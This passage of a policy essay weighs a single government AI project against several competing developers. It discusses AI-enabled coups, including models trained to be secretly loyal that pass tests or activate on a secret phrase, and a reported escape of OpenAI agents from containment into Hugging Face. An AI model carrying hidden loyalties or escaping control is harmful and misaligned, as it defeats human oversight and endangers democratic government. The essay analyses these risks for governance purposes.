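- The government and the project would become more closely entangled. There is only one president, who can give much more attention to one project than to five.

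The last reason is the most relevant to state misuse, and it doesn't depend on who owns the project. A president who wants something from five companies has to send officials to each, as the Pentagon did, but can personally press the chief executive of a single company every day.

Forethought concludes that centralisation is probably harmful overall because it concentrates power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It also expects the design of a project to matter more than the number of projects. A single project could have rules that limit its lobbying or require it to share access. The note's objection is that such rules are only policy, which a powerful enough project could ignore, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling to survive.

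### Replies on theft and on AI takeover

Critics of the note answer that China can steal from the worst-defended of five developers if its model is nearly as good as the best-defended one's. If each developer independently has a one-in-ten chance of having its model stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one of the five does is 41 per cent. A single project would be safer unless its own chance of theft rose above 41 per cent, which would take a very large increase in attacks.

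In the same invented example, if government help cut each developer's chance of theft to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 10 per cent, the same as for a single project without that help. Forethought thinks the US government could provide or require that protection, but says its researchers are not security experts. Theft would spread models to more governments, but this matters less for ordinary state misuse because a government can already download an open-weight model a few months behind the best.

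Another reply is that several projects are more dangerous than one because each adds a chance of AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control. If that happened, it would hardly matter which humans had held power before. Critics point out that the Forethought researchers put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, a lower estimate than many of their colleagues give.

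Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the takeover risk. Suppose merging would remove a fifth of that risk but add three percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 10 per cent would expect merging to reduce it by only two points, and so would oppose merging. Someone who puts it at 40 per cent would expect a reduction of eight points and would favour merging. Showing that rival companies restrain officials well would not settle the argument, since both people may already believe it.

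The urn argument overstates the benefit of merging. The danger depends on how many powerful models people train and how carefully they do it, and one project may train as many models as five companies would. If the companies use similar methods, they would also tend to fail together, so five projects would add less risk than five independent draws.

### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed argument that advanced AI could help a few people seize power. Forethought published both this paper and the earlier note, so the paper is not independent support for the note.

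Davidson and colleagues argue that would-be dictators have usually been stopped by their need for other people's cooperation. A leader needs soldiers to occupy buildings, police to make arrests and officials to keep the ministries running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI could do those jobs, the leader would need fewer people's consent. The paper describes three ways this could happen.

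A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. This could be done openly, and each step could look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency or command. By the time the leader gave an illegal order, the chain of command would no longer include anyone who would refuse it.

Someone inside an AI project could train a model to be secretly loyal to them while behaving normally in every test. Military robots running the model could pass inspection and then turn on the government after the army had deployed them. The danger grows when AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, because a compromised model could pass its loyalty on to them.

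**Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials have sole use of AI systems much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design, hacking or persuasion. They use these systems to gather power gradually, until the rest of the country cannot stop them.

The argument assumes AI that can replace most soldiers and officials, which nobody has yet. For the nearer future, it is more useful as a list of things to watch, because a government could move towards any of the three well before AI can do all the work.

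### What rival developers would change

Competition between developers could help most against exclusive access. If several companies have comparable systems and compete to sell them, courts, newspapers, legislators and opposition parties can buy tools nearly as good as those the plotters have. Leads at the frontier have usually lasted about three months, so plotters would have little time to use an advantage in a coup. But a company may hold back its best model, and officials may encourage this, as the administration did when it opposed wider access to Mythos while some of its own agencies were starting to use it.

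Rival developers help guard against hidden loyalties in AI models mainly by detecting them. A competitor's researchers know how to look for a planted loyalty and would want to find one. Forethought argues that with a single project, few independent people would have the skill to find it. But while a rival can question a public model, it can't examine the version on a classified network, where a planted loyalty would be most dangerous. A loyalty that activates only on a secret phrase could also go undetected despite extensive questioning.

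Having several developers would not by itself stop a leader from demanding loyal systems, because one willing company could build them all. A law requiring the armed forces to use models from several independent suppliers would help, and Davidson and colleagues recommend using several suppliers for critical systems. Anyone planning a coup would then need most of the systems to obey.

Rivalry restrains a government far better when an abuse requires many suppliers' cooperation than when it requires only one. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that five suppliers' systems would each refuse an illegal order 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A government that needs only one willing system would find one 67 per cent of the time. A government that needs at least three of the five to obey would succeed about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if a single supplier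 had built everything.

A leader could defeat this check by choosing suppliers in advance. If the Pentagon drops every company whose models might refuse, the remaining five will refuse less than 80 per cent of the time. The Washington appeals court made this easier when it let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic.

With several companies, an engineer who discovers a plot at one can also take a job at a rival, which will probably believe the warning and understand the evidence. In a single project, a person who resigns may have nowhere else to do the same work. Aschenbrenner wants security that includes "reduced freedom to leave", which would protect the models but make it even harder for staff to leave and warn others. Staff departures will become a weaker check however many projects there are, because as AI takes over more of the research, plotters will need fewer engineers who might object.

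Several developers could also end up serving the same leader. Companies that depend on the same government for contracts and permits may each decide to cooperate without discussing it. They might also agree to divide the rewards. Rivalry restrains an ambitious chief executive more reliably than it restrains a head of state, because the other companies have reasons to resist a competitor who wants to rule them.

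### Designs in between

Some proposals try to keep the advantages of one project without giving the government sole control. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests leaving development to ordinary companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy. Governments would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. The arrangement could have one company or many, and Bostrom does not favor either.

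The model has what he calls a "dual veto". A company can decline to build or sell something it considers dangerous, and the government can forbid something the company wants to sell. In a Manhattan Project for AI, only the government would have a veto.

The company's veto would be strongest if there were just one company. Bostrom accepts that when one of many companies refuses, another may take its place, as OpenAI did in February 2026. But his single company would owe its position to the state, which might subsidise it, waive antitrust law for it and keep advanced chips from its competitors. An executive who refused the Pentagon would risk losing all of that. Madison's warning about branches of government that depend on one another for their pay would fully apply.

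To discourage governments from seizing the company, Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and attracting powerful investors who would defend it. He also describes a technical option in which a group of countries holds cryptographic keys, and the American data centres stop unless enough of those countries send regular approval messages. Washington would be unlikely to accept this because it would be a real check on its power. The foreign governments would also be protecting their investment, so they might well shut down the data centres if Washington seized the company, but not if it put Americans under surveillance.

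Anthropic's stock market listing in November moved the industry a little closer to this model, although it gave outside investors a share of the profits more than control of the company.

In another design that Forethought mentions, a single project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Nobody in the West would race to train the largest model, and the project could not earn monopoly profits to spend on lobbying.

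This design has a serious weakness as a check on a state, because a government that controlled the pre-training project would already hold the model and could adapt it with its own engineers if every company refused to. A loyalty planted during pre-training might also reach all the companies' products at once. The companies would still be useful for detecting it, and they would prevent the project's leaders from having exclusive access to the model.

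An international consortium could be modelled on Intelsat, which countries created to build a satellite communications network. Bostrom explains that members held shares and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the system and use of it. Exceptions included a second chamber in which each country had one vote and a rule that some decisions needed large majorities. The United States dominated at first and gradually lost influence. The Soviet Union built a rival, Intersputnik, so a consortium would not necessarily end the race.

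Other countries' governments would then have the power to refuse. Aschenbrenner sees a coalition of democracies as a source of checks and points to the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against others without each other's consent. A partner with such a right could stop a war it opposed. But it would have much less reason to interfere in the host country's domestic politics, and its own intelligence agencies might want the same capability.

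| Form | Who could refuse the host government? | Could the government get round a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Several private companies | Each company | Usually, by going to another |
| One company with worldwide shareholders | That company | Only by pressure, compulsion, seizure or an open-weight model |
| Shared pre-training project | The project, if independent, and each company that adapts its models | Easily, if it controls the project |
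| Intelsat-style consortium | Member governments, through their votes | By running its own copy |
| Government-owned project | The project's staff and any board with legal powers | By replacing them |

A government-owned project is the only form in the table where everyone who could refuse might work for the person they were refusing.

### What Washington considered in 2026

Aschenbrenner called a government project inevitable. One reason people give is that training might become so expensive that only one organisation can afford it. Forethought replies that rising costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. If AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments can also get what they want through contracts, without a merger.

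Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that, as of 21 May 2026, the laboratories had not merged voluntarily and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to start a national project. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since some of his deadlines run to 2027 or later. Hastings-Woodhouse describes one way this could happen, in which the government uses the act to buy so much computing power that nobody else has enough for a frontier model, though lawyers disagree about whether that would be legal.

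The proposals that did reach politics concerned ownership. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent of the largest AI companies' stock, paid in shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A public fund would hold the shares and give Americans dividends, voting rights and seats on company boards. Three days later President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that his administration already had some form of ownership in about 20 companies.

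Some of the pressure came from the industry. Sam Altman had been pitching a government stake to officials before Sanders spoke, and *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered talks about a 5% stake in July. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund and that Anthropic was staying out. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspected that the companies wanted insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. If he is right, a public stake could make a company's management more dependent on officials and officials less willing to regulate the company.

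David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government and could end in a Chinese-style social credit system. Ma (2026) reported that Sacks still acknowledged that Sanders's proposal appeals even to conservatives.

The size of the stake matters less than whether it carries votes and how many companies it covers. A non-voting 5 per cent share gives officials a financial interest but no power to choose a chief executive. Half the voting shares in every large developer would give the fund great influence over all of them. The companies would still compete for customers, but whoever controlled the fund could press each of them to accept the same government clause. Sanders wants the public to hold that power, but any future president would want to appoint the fund's managers.

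Falling investor confidence could also reduce the number of developers. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that if those two companies fail, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. This would save their research and keep them separate, but neither could be expected to refuse government requests as a private company would.

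### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill with a different aim. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the announcement cited an attack in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the company Hugging Face.

The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists four main measures for the United States:

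- It would ban superintelligence, which it defines to include AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government.
- It would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had rules and a review process in place.
- It would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.
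- It would punish violators with up to 20 years in prison and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

American policy would also be to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls.

The bill would not merge any companies, and its ban on the most powerful systems would remove the tool at the center of the coup argument. The summary describes a ban on any "person or entity" building them but does not name the armed forces or intelligence agencies. If the final law let government laboratories keep building them in secret, the government would have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

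The new agency would also have great power over every developer. During the pause, none could train an advanced model until the regulator was ready, and afterwards each would need its models reviewed. A president who controlled the agency could delay approval for a company that had refused a contract. The board of experts would not prevent this, because it would only advise. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board whose decisions are binding. The bill has not become law.

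### Whether an owner would have to persuade anyone

In February 2026 Hegseth had to summon Amodei, set a deadline and threaten him. If the Pentagon had owned Claude, Hegseth could have given an order. There would have been no usage policy to renegotiate and no company that could sue, and the emails and Michael's memo would probably have stayed in government files.

The need for funding from Congress would check a government-owned project less than it seems to, because most members might not know the project existed. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project and that Harry Truman, though vice president, learned about it only after Roosevelt's death. Aschenbrenner suggests requiring the Senate to confirm the AI project's leaders, which would at least put the project's existence and their names on record.

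Government ownership would have some advantages for citizens. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government but generally not private companies. Congress can subpoena officials, and an agency that owns its system can't cite a supplier's trade secrets to withhold information. These checks work only when outsiders know what to ask about, and even then the courts may never rule on whether the conduct was legal, as in the lawsuits over NSA surveillance.

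The project would also need its researchers, who could threaten to resign together. The government would have to listen as long as they were hard to replace. But their security clearances would make it a crime to publish much of what they knew, and they would have no rival laboratory to join. A company can keep refusing after an employee who objected leaves, because the decision belongs to the company. In a government project, officials could reassign anyone who objected and give the work to someone else, or to a model.
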